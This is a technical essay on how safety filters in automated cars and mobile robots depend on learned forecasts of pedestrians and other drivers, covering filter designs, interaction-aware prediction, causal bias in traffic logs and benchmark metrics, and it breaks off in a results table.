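# Failures of Learned Road-User Forecasts in Safety Filters for Automated Driving and Mobile Robots

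## What a safety filter is and how it uses a forecast of other road users

A safety filter is software in an automated vehicle or mobile robot that checks each action the machine is about to take and replaces any action it cannot show to be safe. Engineers add one because the software that chooses the actions is often a neural network, or something else too complicated to verify directly, and a separate check with a narrow job is easier to analyze. In an empty warehouse, the check involves walls, shelving and the machine's own brakes. On a street, it also involves where pedestrians, cyclists and drivers will be over the next few seconds. Sensors can't measure future positions, so the filter has to use a forecast, which often comes from a model trained on recordings of how people moved in the past. When it does, the filter depends on the same kind of hard-to-verify software it was added to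 check.

### The chain from sensors to brakes

Perception software turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of nearby objects, each with a position and a velocity. The predictor uses the observed motion of road users and the road layout to forecast how each road user will move. A forecast may be one path, several paths with a probability for each, or a region the road user may occupy at each moment. Its horizon is the number of seconds it extends into the future. Some forecasts also depend on what the vehicle itself is about to do. The planner proposes a path and a speed for the vehicle. The safety filter, the last step before the steering and brakes, tests that proposal against the forecast. The process then repeats with newer measurements.

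*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that puts the various designs into one mathematical framework, describes every filter as a monitor plus an intervention. The monitor checks whether the proposed action is a risk, and the intervention adjusts the action or overrides it. Both rely on a fallback manoeuvre, an action the filter keeps available in case the plan becomes unsafe. For a car, this is usually braking to a stop. The filter may never carry out the fallback, but it rejects any action after which the fallback would no longer work. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, keeps this division and adds practical conditions: state estimates fresh enough to act on, corrections the machine can physically make, and a fallback for when the filter's own optimisation fails.

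The planner in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a set of candidate trajectories, and a filter removes the unsafe ones before the planner scores the rest. The filter uses "world assumptions" to predict how other road users will behave, modifies the car's own trajectory, and runs checks that the modified trajectory has to pass. A trajectory counts as safe only under those assumptions.

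How a filter intervenes affects how many tasks a robot can still complete. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, attached filters to learned policies for a robot arm and put a moving object on its table. Without a filter, the arm completed 91% of its simulated tasks but had no protection against collisions. A filter that pushed the arm away from its intended path cut completion to 4%. Their own filter brakes along the intended path, and the arm completed 69% of tasks with the version that forbids contact with a moving arm. At each check, this filter adds a stopping motion to the end of the intended motion and compares the combined motion with every position the object could reach. The arm continues if the combined motion passes, and otherwise executes the last stopping motion that passed.

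The check has to look ahead because a mistake can cause harm later. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, a tutorial by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a car whose steering fails to match a bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road but may already be unable to avoid leaving it. Hsu and colleagues distinguish failures, such as a collision, from unsafe states, which include every state from which the vehicle cannot avoid a failure. The filter is meant to keep the vehicle inside a safe set, which is a group of states where it can remain forever without failure by choosing suitable actions. Large safe sets are hard to find, though a robot that never moves is already in a small one.

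On a race track, the safe set depends only on the car and the track. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) built a filter for a miniature racing car that guards only the track boundaries. It needs no forecast because the map already gives the layout of the track. Near a pedestrian, whether a car at a given distance and speed is in a safe state also depends on what the pedestrian does next. Hsu and colleagues use a state $x$ to describe the robot and its surroundings together, and a disturbance $d$ for whatever the model cannot foresee, including wind, worn motors and human decisions. The forecast supplies the human part of $d$, and each of the three main families of filter uses it differently.

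### Predictive filters

A predictive filter searches in every cycle for a complete escape plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed it as a wrapper for any learned controller. Adapted to traffic, the problem it solves is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0-u_{\text{plan}}\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\notin \hat O_i,\quad x_N\in S.$$

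Here $u_{\text{plan}}$ is the planner's action, $u_0$ to $u_{N-1}$ are the actions the filter considers, and $f$ describes how the vehicle moves. $\hat O_i$ contains every state in which the vehicle would overlap a position forecast for some road user at step $i$. $S$ is a set of states that are safe to end in, such as standing still. If the planner's action can start a sequence that avoids every $\hat O_i$ and ends in $S$, the minimum is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise the filter picks the action closest to the planner's that can start such a sequence. It applies only $u_0$, then solves the problem again in the next cycle.

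When no such sequence exists, Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm returns to the last plan that worked and shortens the horizon by one step per cycle until the machine reaches $S$. This is sound in their setting because the constraints don't change, so a plan that avoided a wall when it was made still avoids it later, provided the model is accurate. Around a cyclist, reusing the old plan is sound only if she has kept to the forecast.

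Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments*, turn that condition into an explicit assumption. Their controller does the planning and the safety check in one optimisation, but the forecast enters in the same place. They write the collision constraint as $g_{n|k}\le 0$, meaning the constraint for future time $n$ given the information available at time $k$, and their proof of safety requires

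$$g_{n|k+1}\le g_{n|k}.$$

A newer forecast may shrink the region where a road user could be, but may never extend it. The method ensures this by growing each pedestrian's region, step by step, to include all the motion that the motion model permits. The proof holds as long as the model does not underestimate where people can go.

The model assumes that a pedestrian follows a graph of pavements and crossings at a reference speed, with random deviations up to a bound $\bar\xi$ and a correction of strength $K$ back towards the middle of the path. Batkovic and colleagues call the assumption that pedestrians are rational and obey the road code "somewhat strict". It is stricter than it looks, because the sideways reach of the forecast region levels off at $\bar\xi/K$ however far ahead the forecast goes. At each step of length $t_s$, the reach is $(1-t_sK)$ times the previous reach plus $t_s\bar\xi$.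 The forecast and the proof therefore don't cover someone who strays further than $\bar\xi/K$ from the pavement in the middle of a block.

They also simulated a failure of the assumption. A wall beside a straight road hides a pedestrian who is about to cross. A controller that plans only around people its sensors detect keeps its speed. The pedestrian comes into view at about 1.5 s, and the car brakes fully but still hits them. At 4 s, some time after the impact, the car is still moving at about 3 m/s. When a virtual pedestrian is added behind the wall, the same controller slows on the approach and yields to the hidden pedestrian. If nobody emerges, it drives on without having stopped. They then ran the controller on a Volvo XC90 on a closed test track, where it solved its equations in at most 40 ms of a 50 ms cycle. This showed that the computation is fast enough for a real car, but the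 pedestrians were simulated, so the test did not show whether real people stay inside the forecast.

A forecast can also arrive as probabilities. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, flew a quadcopter around a walking person and accepted only plans with a collision probability, over the whole horizon, below a threshold:

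$$P(\text{collision at any time up to } T)\le P_{\text{th}}.$$

In their demonstration, $P_{\text{th}}$ was 1%. The constraint is part of the planner rather than a separate filter, but whether a plan passes still depends on the forecast. Their predictor models the person as walking more or less efficiently toward a goal. When people walk to a goal the robot does not know about, or step around a coffee spill, the probability compared with the 1% threshold comes from a model that does not describe their behavior.

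### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the search for an escape plan with a rule about the present instant. The designer finds a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive throughout a safe set. The filter then picks the action closest to the planner's for which

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Well inside the safe set $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all. For vehicle models in which the action enters linearly, this makes a small optimisation problem of a kind that computers solve easily.

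Hsu and colleagues write the rule for one combined state. Splitting that state into the vehicle's part $x_R$ and the other road user's position $p_H$ shows where the forecast comes in:

$$\nabla_{x_R}h\cdot\dot x_R(u)+\nabla_{p_H}h\cdot v_H\ \ge\ -\alpha(h).$$

The filter can change $\dot x_R$ through its choice of $u$, but it does not control $v_H$, the other person's velocity, and must get that value from another source.

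Take a car at speed $v$ behind a cyclist riding at $v_H$, with a gap $d$ between them and a braking limit $b$. A natural choice is $h=d-v^2/(2b)$, the room left over after an emergency stop. The gap changes at the rate $v_H-v$, so with $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$ the rule becomes a cap on the car's acceleration $a$:

$$a\le\frac{b}{v}\,(v_H-v+\gamma h).$$

At 15 m/s, with $b$ at 6 m/s², each 1 m/s of error in $v_H$ changes the cap by 0.4 m/s². If the cyclist has started to brake and the filter still uses a speed 5 m/s above the true speed, the cap is 2 m/s² too high.

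The choice of $h$ also assumes that the cyclist does not move backwards towards the car. At the boundary, where $h=0$, full braking gives $\dot h=v_H$, so the car can obey the rule as long as $v_H$ is not negative. That is safe enough to assume of cyclists, but it is false for a person walking up the road towards the car. The filter's optimisation then has no solution at the boundary, where one is needed.

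The rule also has no time horizon. It uses only the current velocity, $v_H$, which is zero for both a pedestrian standing at the kerb and a lamp post. Designers can instead use the least favourable velocity in some range, in which case the range serves as the forecast. Hsu and colleagues point to worst-case and probabilistic extensions of barrier functions.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats the encounter as a game. The vehicle picks actions that avoid a collision, and an opponent picks, from a fixed set $D$, whatever would bring one about. Let $g(x)$ be a safety margin, for instance the distance to the nearest person, that turns negative in a collision. Starting at the end of the horizon and working backwards, a computer gives every state a value:

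$$V_k(x)=\min\Bigl\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d\in D}V_{k+1}\bigl(f(x,u,d)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

The value is the smallest margin that occurs if both sides play optimally. Once the recursion converges, it gives a value $V$ for an unlimited horizon, and the states with $V\ge0$ form the largest safe set for the given $D$. The filter allows the planner's action if $V$ will remain at least zero afterwards for every $d$ in $D$. Otherwise, it applies the vehicle's best move in the game.

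The forecast here is $D$, a bound on what people can do rather than a prediction of what they will do. A wide $D$ can make robots and vehicles overly cautious. Hsu and colleagues mention robots that freeze among people, and early automated cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Engineers can narrow $D$ with a behaviour model or with what the person has done so far, but Hsu and colleagues warn that this usually removes guarantees for all time unless one adds further assumptions about people. On how to choose the bounds, *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* proposes the game as a common framework for comparing safety rules proposed by companies and academics for automated vehicles, then uses data to tailor them to what road users implicitly expect of each other.

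The computation the method requires also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for the direct numerical solution at six. A car's position, heading and speed use four of these, and one pedestrian's position uses the other two.

### Safe if the forecast holds

The proofs behind these filters all have the same shape. Write $w_t$ for what the road users actually do at time $t$, and $W_t$ for what the forecast allows. If the vehicle starts in a safe state and the model of its own motion is right, then

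$$w_t\in W_t\ \text{for all } t\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{no collision}.$$

In a predictive filter, $W_t$ is the region around each road user at each step. In a barrier function it is the assumed velocity, and in the game it is $D$. If someone leaves $W_t$, the safety guarantee no longer applies, although the car may still miss them by chance.

Hsu and colleagues defend such guarantees against the complaint that they seek absolute safety. They say a guarantee states the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular kind of failure, much as a manufacturer restricts an automated car to certain roads and weather. The behaviour of nearby people is one more condition. This defence is fair but limited, because an operator cannot keep a car away from pedestrians who do something unusual in the way it can keep the car off icy roads. The first sign of unusual behaviour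 also tends to come after the filter has approved the plan.

Probabilistic forecasts weaken the conclusion to "no collision with probability at least $1-\delta$". This permits some collisions even when the model is perfect. It also assumes that the model's probabilities are correct, but a movement that the model rates at one in ten thousand may in fact have a probability of one in a hundred. Hsu and colleagues think guarantees of this type suit a robot vacuum cleaner better than a car.

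A violated assumption can also stop the filter from working at all. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original problem can be solved. This helps after a small disturbance, but it cannot restore braking distance that a car has already used.

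Much of the evidence that filters work comes from settings without other road users. The tutorial by Wabersich and colleagues defines safety through static constraints. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) report a filter that reached a parking space in 99 of 100 simulated trials and had no collisions, but every obstacle in the car park was stationary. These results are good evidence for the optimisation, but they don't show whether $w_t$ stays in $W_t$.

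### Missed threats and false threats

Some forecast errors don't affect the vehicle's plan, such as predicting that a cyclist behind the car will turn left when she turns right. Two kinds of error do matter. In a missed threat, the forecast wrongly predicts that a road user will stay out of the vehicle's path, so the filter approves a dangerous plan. In a false threat, the forecast wrongly predicts that a road user will enter the vehicle's path, so the filter overrides a harmless plan.

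The proofs cover only missed threats. Enlarging $W_t$ never breaks the implication, so a designer can always reduce missed threats by accepting more false ones, until no manoeuvre clears the region and the vehicle stays where it is. Slowing, stopping or detouring more than the actual danger requires is usually called conservatism. It can cause crashes as well as discomfort, for example when the vehicle brakes hard or swerves for someone who was not going to enter its path.

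If the predictor returns no forecast for an object, a naive filter proceeds as though nobody were there and misses the threat. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) describes a filter for a four-legged robot that instead keeps using the previous forecast while it remains valid, then switches to an emergency response, which is not by itself certified as safe. Each forecast also includes the time of the observation it is based on, so a delay shortens the remaining horizon rather than moving the predicted event later.

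### A pedestrian at the kerb

A small example puts numbers on both errors. A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A pedestrian stands 25 m ahead of it, 2 m outside its path. The brakes act 0.3 s after the command and then slow the car at 6 m/s², so to stop it needs

$$15\times0.3+\frac{15^2}{2\times6}=4.5+18.75=23.25\text{ m}.$$

The filter runs once every 0.3 s. If the pedestrian is forecast to stay put, the forecast puts nobody in the car's path within the horizon, and the filter accepts the plan to continue at 15 m/s. The plan would also pass in a game where $D$ contains only standing still, and with a barrier function that counts only people who are in the path or moving towards it.

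At that moment she steps out, straight across the road at 1.5 m/s. By the next cycle she has moved 45 cm and the car 4.5 m. The filter now orders full braking with 20.5 m to go. The brake delay uses another 4.5 m, which leaves 16 m, and the speed at which the car reaches her follows from

$$v^2=15^2-2\times6\times16=33,\qquad v\approx5.7\text{ m/s},$$

or about 21 km/h. This happens 2.1 s after she set off, when she is 1.2 m into the car's path.

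Suppose the forecast had allowed for the step. She can reach the path in 1.3 s, and the car would reach her in 1.7 s at its present speed, so it could hit her. If the car continues for one more cycle, it will have 20.5 m left but need 23.25 m to stop. The filter therefore rejects the plan and brakes at once, and the car stops 1.75 m short of her.

At 15 m/s the car covers those 1.75 m in 0.12 s, so the brake command can come at most 0.12 s late. If it comes $\tau$ seconds late and the car cannot stop in time, the impact speed satisfies $v^2=180\tau-21$. A command two cycles late gives an impact speed of 9.3 m/s. A filter on the 50 ms cycle that Batkovic and colleagues used would just stop the car in time, provided it recognised the step in its next cycle. Faster reactions shorten the distance the car needs to stop, but they cannot prevent every collision. If she had stepped out when the car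 was 22 m away, it would still have hit her at 3.9 m/s, even with instant braking.

The safe set also depends on which movements the forecast allows. If the pedestrian, the opponent in the Hamilton-Jacobi game, is allowed to walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction, she can cut diagonally towards the car and meet it before it stops. The car then needs about 27 m to avoid her, so at 25 m it is already outside the safe set.

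If the pedestrian never leaves the kerb, a filter that allowed for her stepping out has braked the car from 54 km/h to a standstill in 2.8 s for somebody who was waiting, and any driver behind has had to do the same. A car that must always allow for the step would do better to arrive slowly. At 8.8 m/s (32 km/h) or less, ignoring the car's own length, it can either stop short of her or get its front past her before she reaches its path, whatever its distance from her when she steps out. It would have to keep to that speed past every pedestrian who waits that close to the road.

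## Forecasting how others will react to the robot

People in a busy corridor make room for each other, but a predictor that forecasts each person separately leaves this out. When a robot plans around such forecasts and the scene becomes complicated enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a workable path usually exists. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem.

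A simple predictor extends each person's current velocity into the future, and the region where the person might be keeps growing. If a walker's speed is uncertain by 0.5 m/s either way, their position after 4 s is uncertain by 2 m either way, and a few such regions close off a corridor. Engineers blamed this uncertainty and tried to make individual forecasts more precise or cap their spread. Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty has little to do with the problem, and that better forecasts of individuals will not solve it.

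Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the argument in full. Suppose the robot knows exactly which path each of $n$ people will take. The expected cost of a robot path, meaning its length plus penalties for collisions, then reduces to

$$c(X,\bar y_1,\dots,\bar y_n),$$

where $X$ is the robot's path and $\bar y_i$ is the known path of person $i$. The planner can vary only $X$. Each extra person takes up more of a fixed floor area, so the best remaining path gets more expensive, and uncertainty only adds to the cost. Even a sparse crowd can cause trouble. When people walk shoulder to shoulder, the robot has to go around all of them, even if they would have stepped apart to let it through. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. The argument depends on holding everyone's path fixed whatever the robot does, and real people don't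 behave like that.

### Joint, conditional and game-theoretic forecasts

In an interaction-aware forecast, other road users' predicted motion depends on the robot's motion. An ordinary predictor takes everything observed so far, $H$, and returns a distribution $P(Y\mid H)$ over the other road users' future paths, $Y$, usually for one road user at a time.

A joint predictor treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and returns $P(X,Y\mid H)$, a probability for every combination of paths. Trautman starts from separate forecasts and multiplies them by an interaction term, which has one factor for each pair of individuals at each time step:

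$$1-\alpha\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets how wide a margin they keep and $\alpha$ sets how strongly they keep it. With $\alpha=0.99$, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same spot, 0.40 at distance $h$ and 0.99 at $3h$. Combinations in which people walk into each other become very improbable, and in the likely ones their paths bend around each other. The robot then follows its own path from the most probable combination.

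Forecasts for cars also need to account for how drivers adjust to each other. Mészáros (2026), in *Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction for Urban Driving*, points out that separate forecasts for two vehicles leave out these adjustments, which can make a collision look far more likely than it is. Joint predictors, which forecast the vehicles together, can also fail. Mészáros tested several in scenes where paths cross or influence each other, and found that they can predict only one of the possible outcomes. In some cases they failed to predict the correct outcome even when it had become nearly inevitable. The usual accuracy scores, which measure distance from the true path, did not properly test for this.

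A conditional predictor takes $H$ and a candidate plan $X$, and returns $P(Y\mid X,H)$. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) phrases the query as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The planner can repeat this query for each candidate. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), the planner minimises the expected cost under this distribution, so any change to the plan also changes the forecast used to score it.

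Most forecasts are still not conditioned on the vehicle's plan. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that benchmarks typically score forecasts made without that plan. *INTERACT* (2026) argues that accurate general predictors have improved interactive planning only marginally, partly because they ignore what the vehicle intends to do. It proposes conditioning an existing predictor that generates motion step by step on the vehicle's plan, without retraining.

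Game-theoretic forecasts start from what each party wants. They take in a cost function for each party, sometimes with an order of play, and return a strategy for each. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower picks the best reply. If the car leads, its planner solves

$$\min_X J_R\bigl(X,Y^*(X)\bigr),\qquad Y^*(X)=\arg\min_Y J_H(X,Y),$$

where $J_R$ is the car's cost and $J_H$ the other driver's. That driver wants to get somewhere and would rather not crash, unlike the opponent in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, who tries to cause a collision. The order of play matters a good deal. Hu (2025), in *From Gambits to Assurances*, reports an algorithm that works out the best order for a group of robots and cuts the time to complete their tasks by 35% compared with a solver that ignores order. Robots can be programmed to respect such an order, but the driver in the next lane may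 also believe he is the leader.

### Plans that work only if someone yields

Suppose an automated car enters a lane at 10 m/s, 20 m ahead of a driver doing 20 m/s, and accelerates at 2 m/s². If the driver brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by

$$\frac{10^2}{2\times(2+2)}=12.5\text{ m}$$

before the speeds match, which leaves 7.5 m. If he keeps his speed, the car needs a 25 m gap and has only 20 m. He hits it after 2.8 s, with a speed difference of 4.5 m/s (16 km/h).

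A filter that forecasts constant speed for the other car rejects this merge. With the same sensor data, the filter approves it if the forecast is conditioned on the robot's plan and predicts that the other driver will brake. The whole safety margin then comes from braking that the driver has not yet done. The usual fallback manoeuvre of braking to a stop does not help, because stopping in front of a faster car makes the collision happen sooner.

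In the notation of the safety proofs, the allowed behaviour $W_t$ has become $W_t(X)$, a region that can shrink wherever the plan goes. The planner also compares many plans and favours those with convenient predicted reactions. If the predictor overestimates how readily others will yield to a few of these plans, the search will tend to select them. A predictor can therefore be accurate on average and still be wrong about how others will react to the plan the car chooses.

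Trautman warns that a robot would be obnoxious and potentially dangerous if its conditional forecast had everyone giving way to its path, because such a forecast assumes that the robot fully controls the crowd. He prefers the joint forecast because it gives neither the robot nor the crowd priority, and because observations eventually outweigh the prior belief in cooperation. As the robot nears someone who isn't making room, the forecast changes and the robot goes around them.

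That answer is reasonable at walking pace but poor for the car in the kerb example, which needed 23 m to stop, because the evidence that someone will not yield may appear only in the last few metres. The interaction term also makes collisions improbable by construction, so a filter that computed its collision probability from such a forecast would get a low value even for a pedestrian looking at her phone.

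### What recorded merges leave out

Predictors learn about yielding from recordings of traffic, in which human drivers tend to merge when they can see that another driver will let them in. That driver may have waved, flashed the headlights or slowed slightly, and a recording that reduces each car to a moving box will miss most of these signals.

Take 1,000 invented encounters in which half of the drivers would make room for a merging car and half would not. The merging drivers read the cues fairly well. They go ahead in 450 of the 500 encounters with a willing driver and in 50 of the 500 with an unwilling one. The log then contains 500 merges, and the other driver made room in 450 of them, so a predictor trained on it learns that

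$$P(\text{yields}\mid\text{merge})=0.9.$$

A robot that cannot read the cues, and merges whenever the geometry looks right, meets willing and unwilling drivers equally often. For this robot the relevant figure is

$$P(\text{yields}\mid do(\text{merge}))=0.5,$$

where $do$ marks an action imposed from outside rather than one that somebody chose after looking at the situation. The forecast puts the chance of meeting an unwilling driver at 10%, and the true chance is 50%. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because 90% is the correct answer to the question of what happened when people merged.

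*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) draws the same distinction for learned simulators in general. Conditioning a prediction on an action does not by itself identify how others would respond to an action nobody took. Such causal claims need additional assumptions, which the paper recommends that designers state. In the merging example, the assumption would be that the log contains every cue the human drivers used.

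The form of the predictor can make the confusion worse. The predictor in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* forecasts in a single shot, given a possible future trajectory of another road user. In the logs, a trajectory that ends in front of a neighbouring car is mostly one where the neighbour made room, so the end of the trajectory reveals a reaction that should still be uncertain. A step-by-step predictor, such as the one that *INTERACT* adapts, can avoid this problem if each driver's next move depends only on what has happened so far, but it still can't recover the wave or the flashed lights.

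Designers who don't learn others' reactions from data have to assume them. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) forecasts each driver's behaviour with and without the automated car present and attributes the whole difference to the car. Both forecasts come from hand-written rules, and the paper acknowledges that a real driver may brake because of somebody three cars ahead. It calls the simplification "a useful approximation", which is fair for choosing a gap to aim for, but a safety filter that used it would treat a driver who slowed for the queue ahead as one who was yielding to the car.

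### The robot changes the behaviour it meets

Suppose the logs did record every cue. They would still describe reactions to whoever was driving at the time. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, write a pedestrian's next state as

$$y_{t+1}=f_Y(y_t,x_t,u_t,\nu_t),$$

where $x_t$ and $u_t$ are the car's state and action and $\nu_t$ stands for the pedestrian's own intentions. If engineers change how the car drives, they change the $x_t$ and $u_t$ that pedestrians respond to. People who crossed in front of a slow car may not cross in front of one that accelerates.

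This creates what Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call a "chicken-and-egg" problem. A cautious car records only how people behave around cautious driving. Its engineers see that people rarely stray far from the forecast, so they reduce the safety margin and let the car drive more assertively. The reduced margin now applies to behaviour that nobody has recorded, so any statistical guarantee computed from the old recordings no longer holds. New recordings would change the margin and the driving again. Reputation can also create this loop, because drivers who discover that automated cars always back down have less reason to yield to them. Logs of human merges would not include this effect.

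### A safety layer that does not rely on yielding

Engineers can use these forecasts without trusting them by keeping them out of the safety check. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) tested this on a full-size car in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*. In their task, a traffic weave, two cars start side by side and have to swap lanes within a short distance, as they might where a motorway entrance and exit overlap. Each driver has to guess who will go first.

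The planner used a probabilistic model of how the human driver would behave and updated the desired path about three times a second. A controller running 100 times a second followed that path under a constraint from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Leung and colleagues computed the value $V$ of the worst-case game in advance, which took about 70 hours for seven state variables on a coarse grid, and stored it in a table. Whenever $V$ fell to 0.05 or below, the controller had to choose steering and drive force $u_R$ such that

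$$\min_{u_H}\nabla V\cdot f(x,u_R,u_H)\ge0.$$

The constraint requires that no action $u_H$ by the other driver can reduce $V$ any further. Several control actions usually satisfy this, and the controller picked the one that best followed the planner's path. The constraint was soft, so the optimiser could break it, with a large penalty, if nothing else was possible.

The safety layer assumed that the other car had the same power, steering and friction limits as the robot and could change the curvature of its path instantly. It did not assume that the other driver would be courteous. Because the limits are equal, a human-driven car that starts far enough away can never catch the robot, so the calculation converges to a finite unsafe region. Against a more capable car, the guarantee might hold only for a limited time. The calculation covered only one other vehicle.

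For safety, the other vehicle in the main trials was virtual. A person drove it with a joystick and swerved carelessly towards the test car, which had perfect information about its position. Average speeds were about 8 m/s. Leung and colleagues compared three controllers. The first only tracked the planned path and did not react to the swerve. The second switched to the optimal escape manoeuvre near danger. It was the safest by the measure $V$, but it braked hard and swung well outside its lane. The third, the combined controller, was almost as safe as the second and almost as smooth as the first. In a separate simulation, a controller that assumed the human would keep a constant velocity hit him when he curved into its lane, while the combined controller avoided him. Leung and colleagues also ran preliminary trials with a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car, which the test car tracked by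 lidar at about 4 m/s.

The guarantee did not hold. $V$ fell below zero in all cases, which means that, by the layer's own calculation, a sufficiently determined driver could have forced a collision. In one case $V$ fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. A value of −0.3 corresponds to 30 cm of overlap between the cars if both sides play optimally. The main fault was that the calculation treated the robot's steering as instantaneous, when it needs about 2 s to cross its full range.

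A wider buffer would not have fixed this. Cars side by side at 8 m/s start with $V$ at about 0.5, so a threshold above that would have prevented the weave even with a considerate driver. With a threshold of 0.05, the car already swerved when the other driver was slightly off-centre in his own lane.

### Efficient motion and safe motion

The best evidence for interaction models comes from a Caltech cafeteria, where Trautman ran a robot through lunchtime crowds 488 times. At densities near one person per square metre, his joint predictor, extended to cover several possible destinations per person, did about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely. A planner that forecast people independently behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A reactive planner, which responds to people's current positions, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. Ignoring interaction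 was therefore less safe, because a robot that finds no clear path may make large evasive movements among people who don't expect them.

These results support using interaction forecasts to choose a path, but they give weaker support for using them to approve one on a road, where a person who fails to make room for a car may be badly hurt. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues summarise the field similarly. They write that planners that model interaction work better in practice but lack safety guarantees, while planners that ignore it usually get their guarantees from worst-case bounds, which make them conservative.

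Hu proposes dividing the work between filter and planner much as Leung's test car does. The filter guards against the worst human behaviour, and the planner uses a range of interaction forecasts to predict when the filter would intervene. If the planner pursues only its goal, the filter repeatedly overrides it, and each override delays the car and may involve a harsh last-minute manoeuvre. A planner that predicts overrides can adjust early. If its forecast of the other driver is wrong, the car loses some efficiency, but the filter still applies its own test.

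This arrangement works less well in dense traffic, where some manoeuvres are impossible unless others adapt. In the merging example, a filter that allows for the driver behind keeping his speed requires a gap of 25 m. If it also allows for him accelerating at 2 m/s², as hard as the merging car, the speeds never match and no gap is large enough until he reaches some top speed. To merge, the car needs a filter that assumes he won't speed up into the car in front of him. That assumption is much more likely to hold than the assumption that he will brake, but it is still a forecast of how he will react.

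## Why learned forecasts fail on rare behaviour

A safety filter depends most on its forecast when somebody does something unusual, such as stepping off the kerb without looking or speeding up to keep a merging car out. Learned predictors tend to be weakest at those moments because recordings contain few such moments and the usual training and scoring methods give them almost no weight.

### How engineers train and score a predictor

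The survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual prediction horizon for vehicles as three to six seconds. Engineers train a predictor by giving it the start of short clips of recorded traffic. They then adjust its parameters until its predictions are close to what the road users did in the rest of each clip.

A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, so many predictors output $K$ guesses, often five or six, each of which is a complete path. The standard scores count only the guess closest to the recorded path. If $y_t$ is the recorded position at step $t$ and $\hat y^k_t$ is the position in guess $k$, the minimum average displacement error and the minimum final displacement error are

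$$\text{minADE}_K=\min_k\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat y^k_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{minFDE}_K=\min_k\lVert\hat y^k_T-y_T\rVert.$$

Benchmarks average both scores over all clips. Neither score depends on the other guesses or the probabilities that the predictor assigns to them. A low score therefore means that one guess was close, but the filter still cannot identify which one.

Take 1,000 invented clips of pedestrians waiting at a kerb. In 999 of them the pedestrian stays put, shuffling a little, and in one she steps out at 1.5 m/s. Predictor A uses all its guesses on people who stay. Its minADE is 0.10 m when they do, and about 2.25 m over a 3 s horizon when one steps out. Predictor B saves one guess for the step, so its error is 0.10 m in that clip too. With one guess fewer for the shuffling, its error in the other clips rises slightly, to 0.103 m. The benchmark scores are

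$$\text{A: }\frac{999\times0.10+2.25}{1000}=0.102\text{ m},\qquad \text{B: }\frac{999\times0.103+0.10}{1000}=0.103\text{ m}.$$

Predictor A wins the benchmark, although it misses every pedestrian who steps out.

Even if a predictor gave the step its true probability of 0.1%, the 1% collision threshold that Fisac and colleagues used for their quadcopter would still allow the vehicle to drive on.

### Few examples of danger

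Crashes are too rare in public recordings to test predictors on them directly. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) instead used risky scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic. They ranked about 170,000 scenes by danger, using measures such as speed, acceleration and time to collision. They also calculated what would have happened if each road user in turn had continued along the lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might, while everyone else moved as recorded. This identifies scenes that look calm only because somebody braked early. They trained and validated predictors on the safer 80% of scenes and tested them on the riskiest 20%.

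The two predictors were MTR, which led Waymo's public rankings at the time, and A-VRNN, a simpler recurrent network. The collision rate is the average number of other road users' recorded tracks that a forecast path runs into.

| | Safer scenes (validation) | Riskiest scenes (test) |
|---|---|---|
| MTR, average error | 0.72 m | 0.74 m |
| MTR, final error | 1.59 m | 1.59 m |
| MTR, collision rate | 0.044 | 0.100 |
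| A-VRNN, collision rate | 0.042 | 0.099 |
| Recorded tracks, collision rate | 0.005 | 0.017 |

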